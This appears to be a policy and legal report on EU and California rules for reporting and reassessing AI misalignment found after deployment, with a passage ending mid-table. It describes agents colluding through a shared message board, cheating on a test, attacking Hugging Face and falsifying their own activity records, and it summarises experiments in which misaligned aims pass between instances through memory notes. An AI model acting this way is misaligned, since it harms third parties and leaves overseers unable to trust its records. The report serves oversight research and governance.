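# Legal and framework duties to report and reassess AI misalignment found after deployment

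## What is misalignment found after deployment, and can it spread gradually?

Misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims or act in ways that its developer did not intend. It can be small, such as an email assistant softening a message that its user told it to send word for word, or alarming, such as a model copying itself to an outside computer so that a running copy survives shutdown. Both examples come from Das, Tay and colleagues' *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), where an agent counts as misaligned if it "pursues a goal its operator or user did not request and would not endorse". An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and can use tools, such as a file system or a web browser.

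Developers test models for misalignment before release, but sometimes find it only after deployment. The misaligned trait may have been present all along, but too rare or too dependent on circumstances for the tests to reveal. It may also have become common only as the model was used.

Misalignment concerns a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. A model may be able to write working malware but never do so unasked. A developer can measure an ability by telling the model to try its hardest, but to measure a propensity it has to watch what the model does in situations that somebody thought to set up. A propensity is a frequency, such as the share of tasks of a certain kind in which a model cheats, and it can go up or down.

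Deployment means any use of a model for real work, inside the developer's company or by outside users. External release means making the model available to people outside the developer (the EU legal term is "placing on the market"). A model can be deployed well before its external release, for instance to write its developer's own code.

When a developer discovers misalignment in a deployed model, two kinds of duty may follow. A reporting duty requires the developer to tell an authority that a defined event has happened. A reassessment duty requires it to redo or revise a risk assessment when the basis for that assessment has changed, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Similarly, an engineer who learns that the steel in a bridge is weaker than the calculations assumed has reason to reassess the bridge even if it hasn't failed.

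The duties come from three sources. In the European Union, developers that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commit to assess severe risks and to deal with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The California law SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers also bind themselves, to varying degrees, through safety frameworks, which are their published policies on how they assess and limit severe risks from their models.

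### Why tests before release miss things

One reason misalignment is found after deployment is that testing can miss rare traits. Suppose a trait appears in one task out of 100,000. A developer that runs 10,000 test tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing it even once. If the model then handles ten million tasks a day after release, the trait will appear about a hundred times a day. These numbers are invented, but any developer whose model does far more work after release than before it faces the same problem.

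More testing alone would not close that gap, because test tasks are not a fair sample of real ones. This is the main argument of *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, a May 2026 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. A model might consider an overreaching strategy only when someone gives it an unusually ambitious real task and it clearly has the computing power and access to carry it out. A test that offers neither would then record a rate of zero, however often the developer repeats it.

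Models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it. To guard against this, Das and colleagues had another model read each agent's private notes, and they discarded every run where the notes mentioned a possible test. They call this "conservative rather than foolproof", since an agent may recognise a test without writing that down.

Finally, most tests start each task with one agent and an empty memory, but deployed agents increasingly start from whatever earlier agents left behind.

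### The argument for spread

The Redwood post bases its argument on that last fact. In its scenario, a model starts with largely benign motives. Then, in some rare context, one running copy of the model (an instance) adopts an aim its developer did not intend, which the tests did not show for the reasons above. Something the instance writes reaches other instances, some of them adopt the same aim, and their writing spreads it further. Eventually the aim is common across the deployment, and the risk assessment made before release no longer describes how the model behaves. In the worst version, which the post calls consistent adversarial misalignment, the model works against its developer across most of its uses.

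According to the post, behaviour can spread between instances of a language model even though the model's weights, the numbers that training fixes, stay the same. Each instance sees only its own input and retains nothing when it stops, but if other instances wrote part of that input, their behaviour can pass to it through the text.

A trait can spread between instances in ordinary ways. Agents work in shared collections of code and documents, and an agent that finds a habit demonstrated there may continue it. Many agents have a persistent memory, made up of notes that the software loads into every new session. Agents that read the web can pick up what other instances posted in public. The post adds a more drastic possibility, in which an instance could gain unauthorized access inside the developer's company and change the instructions or memory that other instances receive. Only this last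 route requires much planning. A trait can spread through the others without any instance intending it.

Redwood argues that a misaligned aim would spread if it is ambitious and long-term, because such aims are "sticky". An instance with such an aim is more likely to achieve it if more instances work towards it, so it has a reason to recruit others. A passing quirk gives an instance no such reason, though it may still spread by imitation.

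The post compares this with an older concern, deceptive alignment, in which a model comes out of training already misaligned and hides it. Such a model has to avoid detection through nearly all of the developer's training and auditing. A trait that arises in deployment doesn't, because it did not exist then. Redwood concludes that spread could become dangerous at a lower level of capability than deceptive alignment, and calls spread the most plausible near-term route to consistent adversarial misalignment.

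Subliminal learning is a related effect, but it occurs during training. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that when a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for cats, generates unrelated data like strings of numbers, a "student" model trained on that data sometimes picks up the trait. The effect is disputed, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a resource-efficient fine-tuning method. Redwood speculates that something similar might happen through text that a model instance reads without being trained on it, but expects that any seriously misaligned behaviour that spread this way in current models would be easy to notice.

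### Grok, July 2025

The post's real-world example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which answers users publicly on X. For a period in July 2025, Grok often called itself "MechaHitler". Redwood interprets this as a character trait that began by accident and spread through the internet during deployment, as Grok read its own earlier posts and kept using the name.

The mechanism is plausible for a bot that posts on a public forum, but this case is weak evidence for it because the post mentions it only in passing and does not trace which posts influenced which. A change in the bot's instructions, or provocation by users, could produce much the same behavior. The failure was also very conspicuous and did not involve a hidden aim. The episode shows that a released model's public character can change quickly in use, but it does not show how much of the change in Grok came from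 its own earlier posts.

### The OpenAI agents, July 2026

A much better documented case came a year later. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant each to work alone. Some of them found they could leave each other messages in a software store they all used. They used these messages to cheat together, and on 11 July hundreds of them began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

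In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the agents' communication with each other. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the board.

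One agent with an impossible task posted the first message on the evening of 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files. Agents joined the attack even faster. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in it when one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose above 90% of the 533 agents active in that period. In all, about 700 agents joined the attack. Their reasoning shows that they recognised it was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it might help the common effort to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

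Smaller habits also spread between agents. One agent had trouble with clutter on the board, so it set up its own inbox and told others to use it. Hours later, another agent looked at an inbox of this type, decided to adopt the convention, and did. A method for falsifying parts of the agents' own activity records eventually spread to about 7% of the agents in the dataset. After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a scheme for signing messages, though the agents that invented it were gone.

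So behaviour can spread between instances at scale within days, without an outsider planting it. It is unclear how far this applies to a released product. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also describes the agents as models under test. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend for production. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off its cyber safeguards for the test. The test also encouraged cheating, because its makers estimate that about 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the required way. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never appeared on the board.

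It is also unclear how much of this behaviour spread from one agent to another. Most of the agents that found the board were already looking for a way to cheat. There had also been an earlier board. OpenAI says it wiped the shared store on 6 July, and within two days agents had started again, including one that founded the main board without knowing of any other. A propensity in the model seems to have kept producing the behaviour, while the board spread techniques, joint projects and the willingness to join an attack. One researcher suggested that training to collaborate with other agents could explain why they followed each other's requests, but the investigation did not cover this. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and say they expect there are errors they have not caught.

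### Experiments on passing a trait between instances

Experiments can separate factors that are mixed together in the July case. Das and colleagues tested whether a misaligned agent can leave an aim behind for a well-behaved one to carry out. Each trial has two sessions. In the first, the researchers give an agent a misaligned aim through its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user speaks. They set up the session so that the agent cannot yet act on the aim but can write to its memory. In the second, a fresh agent with neutral instructions and an unrelated task inherits that memory and can act on the aim. A trial counts as a success only if the first agent writes the aim down and the second carries it out.

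The study used 20 scenarios and 11 models. In one scenario, a bank's records show that a customer under suspicion has simply moved abroad, and the misaligned act is to freeze the account and enter the customer in a fraud database. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 7 of 8 trials after inheriting the memory, and in 0 of 8 when the first agent had ordinary instructions.

Across the ten models that could be fully tested, the aim passed on and led to action in 58% of trials when the first agent's instructions stated it outright, ranging from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figure was 18% when the instructions described only the agent's values, outlook and habits, without telling it to pursue the aim or pass it on through memory. Removing the memory cut the success rate from 71% to 11% in the scenario and model pairs used to compare defences. The aim still spread in some trials because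 the first agents wrote it into ordinary files and some later agents came across it.

An inherited note can still affect behavior many sessions later. In ten pairings of model and scenario, the team inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the one that wrote the note and the one that inherited it. The memory grew substantially in eight pairings, and five of those still led to the misaligned act nearly every time. The effect faded in the other three, which were the most harmful in the set. In one of these, an intervening agent had added a warning that the earlier note was malicious.

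The experiment measures what happens after a first misaligned instance exists, so these percentages are not estimates of how often misalignment occurs by itself. The researchers ran an automated search for prompts that would produce the behaviour, then took their measurements with the most effective ones. In the control trials, which used neutral instructions from the start, no model ever pursued the misaligned aim.

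Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) centre *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* on that distinction, using terms from epidemiology. A "mutation" is a first deviation that no other agent suggested, "contagion" is its adoption by agents exposed to it, and "recovery" is an affected agent's return to proper behaviour. An agent that would almost never invent a forbidden shortcut may still follow one that looks like work already in progress.

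To test this, Wu and colleagues built 20 scenarios and compared agents on normal tasks with agents told to continue a half-finished, unsafe piece of work. Across four model set-ups, the agents carried out the harmful act in 0–5% of normal tasks and 40–95% of inherited ones. They were also 5 to 45 percentage points more likely to cause the harm when they inherited the work than when they were asked for the same harm directly. A developer that tests agents only on tasks they start from scratch would therefore measure only the lower range. However, a deliberately modified model wrote the unsafe material, and the sample is too small to show how rare first deviations are. The experiment also did not test whether unsafe behaviour spreads through a chain of agents, and Wu and colleagues say they have not demonstrated a self-sustaining outbreak.

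A chain grows when each affected session passes the trait to more than one later session on average. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 later sessions read each affected session's notes. If 4% of those readers adopt the trait and write it down in turn, each affected session produces 0.8 new ones, and the trait dies out. At 6%, each produces 1.2, and a single case leads to almost forty new cases in the twentieth round. A modest change in how many sessions share a memory, or in how readily a new model follows inherited notes, can move a deployment from one outcome to the other with no new misalignment at the source.

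Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) set out to produce chains in *Mind Viruses*, and their results are more reassuring. They define a mind virus as an idea that leads any agent adopting it to pass it on. In one of their two settings, six agents shared a coding project, and one had instructions to spread an ideology by direct message. The researchers used a language model to evolve those instructions over many generations to make them as contagious as possible. They counted an agent as infected if its own memory file ended up clearly advocating the idea.

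Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread widely. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up whale conservation alongside its programming work. The idea of AI supremacy over humans spread among DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash agents, but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. When the idea had to pass through one intermediary to reach the rest of the team, it mostly went no further. A short warning about such ideas in the agents' instructions stopped nearly all spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the risk "real but currently limited".

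*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports the closest thing to slow drift. Models with default settings played repeated three-player games that set each player's interest against the group's, and they became more anti-social over the rounds. Repeating their instructions often made this behaviour worse. These games reward exploitation, so the drift may be partly a reasonable response to the rules.

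### How likely is the full scenario?

In May 2026, Redwood itself called consistent adversarial misalignment by this route "still quite unlikely right now". It reasoned that current models were too unreliable, and too poor at long-term planning and concealment, to take over a deployment before someone noticed. Anthropic gave a similar reason in its risk report on Claude Mythos, and Redwood largely agreed with it.

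If misalignment did not spread in earlier deployments, Redwood finds it reasonable to expect that it probably won't spread with a slightly more capable model, but only as long as each deployment resembles the last. Past deployments become weaker evidence each time the model and its surroundings change. Models are gaining the skills whose absence makes spread unlikely now, and developers are giving them longer memories and wider access.

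In July, hundreds of agents kept up a joint project for days. That is more persistence than "poor long-term planning" suggests, so it weakens one reason to doubt Redwood's scenario. But the July events do not support the rest of the scenario, which centres on an ambitious, self-recruiting aim. The agents were trying to pass a test. In the transcripts the investigators read, the agents that reasoned about tampering with records aimed to fool the automated scorer, not the people running it.

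Milder traits spread more easily in the trials Das and colleagues ran with a stated aim. Clearly harmful aims were passed on 48% of the time, and aims that were merely unwanted in their context 68% of the time. When a second model screened each memory note before storage, the rate for harmful aims fell to 14%, but the rate for merely unwanted ones fell only to 40%, because a note carrying such an aim reads like an ordinary policy or a lesson learned. Papadopoulos and colleagues found the same pattern. If misalignment does spread in a released model in the near future, it is more likely to be something that looks harmless in each individual case than a plot.

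### An incident and a rate

The attack on Hugging Face is easy to describe as an event because it began on 11 July 2026, had a victim, and investigators could trace it to particular agents and a particular discovery. The message board had grown from 53 agents to several hundred before any of this happened.

Suppose the email assistant that softens its users' messages does so in one message out of 10,000 at release and one out of 100 three months later, because instances have been picking up the habit from shared notes. The recipients cannot tell that the words are not the sender's, and many of the senders will never find out. The increase did not happen on any particular day, and it came from a large number of notes, each of which looks like reasonable advice about tone. Unlike a discrete incident, which has a date, a victim and a cause, gradual spread shows up as a rising rate, and somebody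 must measure that rate at least twice to know that it is rising.

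## When must a developer report a serious incident under EU rules?

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and to report relevant information about them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". These models are capable and widely used enough that they could harm public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

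### A definition made for AI systems

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

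So the harm must already have happened. The definition also concerns AI systems, while Article 55 concerns models. Under the Act, a model is a component, essentially a set of weights, and a system is a finished set-up that uses the model for some purpose. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a 2026 article for the legal publication Lawfare, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch trace the mismatch to the law's history. Its drafters began with systems built for a specific purpose, such as sorting job applications. When they added rules for models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, they reused the definition of a serious incident without adapting it.

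The four harms suit a system with a known purpose and user, such as a diagnostic tool that misses a tumour. They suit a model less well, because much of what can go wrong with a model, such as the theft of its weights, hurts nobody at first. The definition is imprecise even for systems. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised this.

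The European Commission has partly addressed the problem in its guidelines on general-purpose models, which Foo (2025) covered for Reuters on 18 July 2025 in *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*. Paragraph 103 of the guidelines extends the term "serious incident" to serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, such as cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters. Self-exfiltration means that the model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

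Later documents add little about the threshold for reporting. The European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 (September 2025) explain the separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and expressly exclude the duty in Article 55, so a final version would not have helped. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a reporting template for models. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes it as a set of fields to fill in, which helps a developer that has already decided to report. The Commission does not seem to have issued further guidance on the threshold since, and in October 2026 Bastians and Herbosch were still asking the AI Office to clarify it.

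### What the Code requires

Most of the detail is in Commitment 9 of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Independent experts drafted the Code and the European Commission approved it.

Measure 9.1 requires signatories to look for incidents by reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also make it easier for users, and for companies that build on the model, to report incidents by telling them which channels exist. Signatories must "consider" monitoring methods listed elsewhere in the Code, including bug bounties, watching public forums and software repositories, and reading the model's hidden reasoning, but they can choose among them.

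According to the Code's preamble, this work has to start early because the relevant information may be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a developer learns of an incident. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, some of the agents had falsified parts of their own activity records.

Measure 9.2 lists nine items that a developer must track, document and report to the best of its knowledge:

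1. the start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximation
2. the harm, and the victim or affected group
3. the chain of events that led to it
4. the model involved
5. a description of the available material on the model's involvement
6. what the developer has done or intends to do in response
7. what it recommends that the authorities do
8. a root cause analysis, covering the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs and other factors behind those outputs, and any safeguards that failed
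9. patterns found while monitoring the released model that could reasonably be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses

The first report needs only items 1 to 7. If the developer doesn't have some of this information yet, it records what is missing and files anyway. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* interprets this as a duty to report what is known so far. The root cause analysis, the most informative item for a misaligned model, can come later.

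Measure 9.3 sets the deadline for the first report according to the harm that the model's involvement led to. The last column of the table shows whether the Act's definition of a serious incident includes that harm.

| First report due within | Result of the model's involvement | In Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes |
| 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and (self-)exfiltration of weights | No |
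| 10 days | A person's death | Yes |
| 15 days | Serious harm to physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Yes |

The order of the deadlines seems to reflect urgency more than severity. A disabled power grid or an ongoing intrusion may get worse by the hour, and an authority that learns of it quickly can still limit the damage.

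The scope of the five-day deadline is open to dispute. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition of a term prevails where there is one, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity. A developer could therefore argue that the deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of the four listed harms. The counter-argument is that signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in accordance with AI Office guidance, and the Commission's guidelines treat serious breaches as serious incidents in their own right. That seems the stronger argument to me only if a court accepts the guidelines, which do not bind it.

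After the first report, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with all nine items within 60 days of resolution. For example, if a developer learns on 1 September that its model has carried out a serious cyberattack, the first report is due by 6 September. If the developer files on that day, updates are due by 4 October and 1 November, and if it resolves the incident on 10 November, the final report is due by 9 January. Under the Code's definition, resolving an incident requires measures to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks as well as repairing the damage. A developer that fixed the vulnerability but did not investigate why its model carried out the attack would not have resolved the incident.

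If several similar serious incidents occur within these periods, the developer may cover them in the reports on the first one, as long as it meets the first one's deadlines. Each event must itself be a serious incident, so the rule does not allow many smaller events to be combined into one serious incident. Measure 9.4 requires developers to keep the documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

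### When the clock starts

The deadlines run from the day the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident, which may be long after the incident. If a regional power grid fails on 1 March and investigators tell a developer on 20 March that its model probably wrote the faulty control software, the two-day deadline expires on 22 March. The developer can't wait for proof, because a suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the disruption is enough to trigger the duty.

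This starting point is fair to a developer that cannot see how its customers use a model, but a developer that monitors less will usually learn of incidents later. Measure 9.1 and the Act's ban on undue delay discourage this. However, the Code does not define awareness, so it is unclear, for instance, whether a company is aware once an engineer has seen the logs or only once its safety team has.

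The first reporting deadline starts to run only when a developer learns that its model's misaligned behavior has contributed to a listed harm or a serious breach. A developer could know for months that its model tends to cheat on long tasks without triggering that deadline.

### What the deadlines leave out

None of the four deadlines covers a change in what a model tends to do, although the Code does address misalignment. An appendix lists misalignment with human intent, and "colluding" with other AI models, among the possible sources of systemic risk. Loss of control over a model is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Under the Code, a change in a model's tendencies is a reason to update the Model Report, but Commitment 9 does not make it a reason to file an incident report.

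The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have materialised but didn't. Commitment 9 mentions near misses only in item 9, as patterns connected to a serious incident. If an agent tries to copy its weights to an outside server and a firewall stops it, the developer has no incident to report. If another agent succeeds a month later, the failed attempt belongs in the file on that incident, though not necessarily in the first report.

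Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, reads the Code as having two tiers, with a high threshold for reporting and a much lower one for tracking. That is a fair description, but the tracking information mostly stays inside the company. The AI Office sees it only if a serious incident occurs, the developer updates one of its other documents, or the Office asks.

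Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) make a related criticism in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*. They object that the Commission's draft for high-risk systems assumes one system, one occurrence and one line of causation. Their example is the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any agreement between sellers. There was harm, but no particular day on which anything malfunctioned. Commitment 9 is somewhat more flexible because it accepts approximate dates and indirect causes, but it still calls for a start, an end, a victim and a chain of events.

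### Could a broader reading cover these cases?

The duty is arguably wider than the deadlines suggest. Signatories agree to interpret every commitment in light of its objective, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. According to the preamble, this purposive interpretation is "particularly important" because AI develops so fast. Commitment 9 applies "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before a model reaches the market. Measure 2.1, on identifying risks, refers to information about near misses that developers gather under Commitment 9, which suggests that tracking near misses is already part of that commitment.

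Bastians and Herbosch start from the purpose of reporting, which is to inform the AI Office of dangers that only the developer can see. They argue that developers should have to report a near miss when it indicates a material increase in a model's systemic risk. They would also require a report when any of the other risks named in the Code, including loss of control, materialises or materially increases. They think the current text, read in light of its purpose, could already cover all this, but they want the AI Office to confirm it.

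The Code's wording and structure make it hard to argue that developers must report near misses. By definition, a near miss involves no serious incident. Where the drafters wanted near misses to have consequences, as in the rules on updating a Model Report, they named them alongside serious incidents, but they did not do so in the list of deadlines. The lifecycle phrase affects when an incident can count but does not change the definition of an incident. The policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends expanding mandatory reporting to near misses, which would be unnecessary if developers already had to report them.

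EU lawyers consider a text's wording and purpose together. In *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the European Commission interprets a different commitment of the Code using the text's ordinary meaning, context and purpose, along with the principles of proportionality and practical effectiveness. Applied to Commitment 9, that method can plausibly broaden an unclear term such as "cybersecurity breach". It also supports a duty to record near misses, since the preamble calls for developers to collect information before anything serious happens. It gives much weaker support to a duty to send those records to the AI Office, and weaker still to a duty to report a change in a model's propensities when there has not been even a near miss.

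### Was the Hugging Face attack reportable?

Whether a developer must report an event can depend heavily on interpretation, even when the event is as dramatic as the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that OpenAI had to report the attack, but their argument takes several steps.

The duty probably did not apply under the Act's definition alone. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public information suggests a sufficiently serious infringement of fundamental rights. The definition also covers serious harm to property, but "property" here appears to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none.

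So the argument relies on the Commission's addition of serious cybersecurity breaches. A breach "related to the model" could mean an attack on the developer in which someone steals the model. Bastians and Herbosch reply that the phrase can also cover attacks by a model, because in "self-exfiltration" the model itself carries out the breach. This reply is not conclusive, because the weights stolen in self-exfiltration still belong to the developer. Their appeal to Measure 9.3 is more convincing, because the measure covers any case in which a model's involvement led to a serious breach and does not specify whose computers were breached.

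The breach must also be serious, but neither the guidelines nor the Code defines "serious" for this purpose. Bastians and Herbosch point to the agents' escape from their isolation from the internet and from each other, the number of agents that joined the attack, and the falsified transcripts. These facts concern the agents' conduct much more than the harm to Hugging Face. If such conduct makes a breach serious, the threshold already depends partly on misalignment, but a developer could reasonably insist on measuring the damage instead.

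Finally, the Act had to apply to the models. The internal model behind most of the attacking agents was not on the market, so it could not have triggered the duty by itself. But OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the other agents, on 9 July, two days before the attack began. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's indirect involvement was enough to bring the incident under the Act, and that a meaningful report then had to cover the internal model as well.

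This is why they expect similar events to go unreported. If OpenAI had run the same test with only its internal model, the same attack might have fallen outside the duty to report. They also cite an incident in May 2026, when OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI apparently did not report that incident to the AI Office. They infer that developers may read the duty narrowly, which is reasonable, although one omission is not enough to establish OpenAI's legal reasoning. In contrast, Hennis describes a 2026 case in which OpenAI reported its agents' activity on a German wiki, even though that activity may not have met the Act's threshold.

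### Models that are not on the market

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development of models before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. In September 2026, the regulatory news service MLex (2026) reported that lawyers and lawmakers disagreed about what this means for an internal model that escapes from a test and acts on real systems.

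The Commission told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess incidents case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty. He said the Act needs an update if the exemption does cover escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

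Uuk's argument is strongest for an agent that reaches outside systems, because it is then hard to describe what happened as a contained test. The argument is weaker for a model that spends months writing its developer's own code and is never used outside the company. The research exemption may not cover that model, since it is doing ordinary work, but nobody outside the company has received it. Bastians and Herbosch mention that some legal authors think the Act's duties already apply while a developer is building a model that it plans to release in the EU, although the Commission cannot enforce them until the release. On this view, the duties would still not cover a model that its developer never intends to release.

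### Who is bound, and what the AI Office can do

Signing the Code is voluntary. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Commitment 9, and Meta refused to sign the Code.

A company that does not sign the Code must still meet every obligation in Article 55. It must report serious incidents without undue delay and show by other adequate means that it complies. It has no fixed deadline in days, but it would struggle to justify waiting a month to report a cyberattack when its competitors have promised to do so within five days. Signatories get no immunity, because the Code's opening section states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. They do gain a known standard and what the Commission has called "increased trust", and enforcement against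 them concentrates on whether they keep to the Code.

Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness. The obligations already apply to newer models, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). These fines apply to infringements of the Act, so missing a deadline in the Code matters mainly as evidence that the provider reported too late.

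The Commission can also demand documents and information under Article 91 and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first formal requests, which the AI Office sent in late August 2026. One set covered safety, security and post-release monitoring of models. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

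Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that ignores such a request risks a fine. One lawyer therefore understated the Act when telling MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict a model's presence on the European market and can only impose fines.

These powers help only if the AI Office learns of problems, and it does not depend entirely on developers for that. Help Net Security describes an anonymous channel for employees and contractors to report what they have seen, and a separate complaints channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. An engineer who notices a model's behaviour drifting can use the anonymous channel even when the developer has no serious incident to report.

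## When must a developer reassess a released model under the EU Code?

Under the Code, a developer may have to reassess a released model even when it has no incident to report. Before release, the developer gives the AI Office an argument that the model's risks are acceptable. If the developer later has good reason to think that the argument no longer holds, it must assess the risks again. This duty comes from several measures read together, all of which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the Code's text.

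The duty concerns systemic risks, which come from the most advanced capabilities and could affect the EU market on a large scale. An assistant that softens its users' emails is misaligned but probably poses no such risk. Loss of control is a systemic risk. The Code describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and names misalignment as one possible cause.

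### The argument in the Model Report

Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For example, a developer might write that its justification would fail if different customers' agents began to share memory, or if the model cheated on more than 1 in 1,000 long tasks.

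Whether a change in behaviour undermines the justification depends on what the developer argued. For loss of control, Measure 4.1 requires measurable risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", though the developer may add propensities to the definition. Suppose one company argues that its model could not evade human oversight even if it tried, while another argues that its model could but almost never tries. If both models start trying more often, the second company loses part of its argument, while the first can say that nothing relevant has changed.

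Arguing that a model is unable to do something dangerous is usually safer than relying on what it tends to do, and inability is largely why Redwood considered dangerous spread unlikely in May 2026. But inability gets harder to argue as models improve, so justifications will have to depend more on models' tendencies.

The justification must also include a safety margin for later changes in the sources of risk and for errors in the assessment. This margin helps clarify when a justification is "materially undermined". A small rise in a bad tendency should fit within the margin, but a rise that uses up most of it should count as material.

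### Monitoring after release

Measure 3.5 requires developers to conduct "appropriate" monitoring of a model from the day it goes on the market until they retire it. They must gather information about the model's capabilities, propensities, effects and affordances (what its set-up allows it to do, such as which tools it can use). One stated purpose is to determine whether the Model Report needs an update. If a developer runs its own products on the model, it must also monitor the model inside those products, where shared memories and other agents can influence it.

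*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists three kinds of information that such monitoring draws on: how companies integrate and use a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what impacts and incidents follow. A habit that spreads without hurting anyone would show up mainly in data on use. When other companies build on a model, they may hold much of that data. The AI Office met with signatories on 17 July 2026 and discussed how data on models' real-world use and behaviour could complement tests before release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

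The Code does not expressly require a developer to measure the same tendency more than once, but Measure 1.2 comes close by requiring "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies in its framework. These can depend on time, training compute or access to new tools, among other things. A developer that repeats a propensity test every month, in the environment where its agents work, has a good chance of seeing a trend. But if a developer's trigger points all concern training, it may never run the test again after release.

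Outside researchers provide a partial check. The developer must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning where available and a version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it generally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But evaluators who test the model with an empty memory could miss a habit that comes only from notes stored in a working deployment.

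### Grounds for an update

Measure 7.6 requires a developer to make an update when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification has been materially undermined. It gives five examples of such grounds, and none of them requires harm to have occurred.

| Example in Measure 7.6 | Could gradual change without harm qualify? |
|---|---|
| A condition that the developer listed in the Model Report has materialised | Only if the developer listed a suitable condition |
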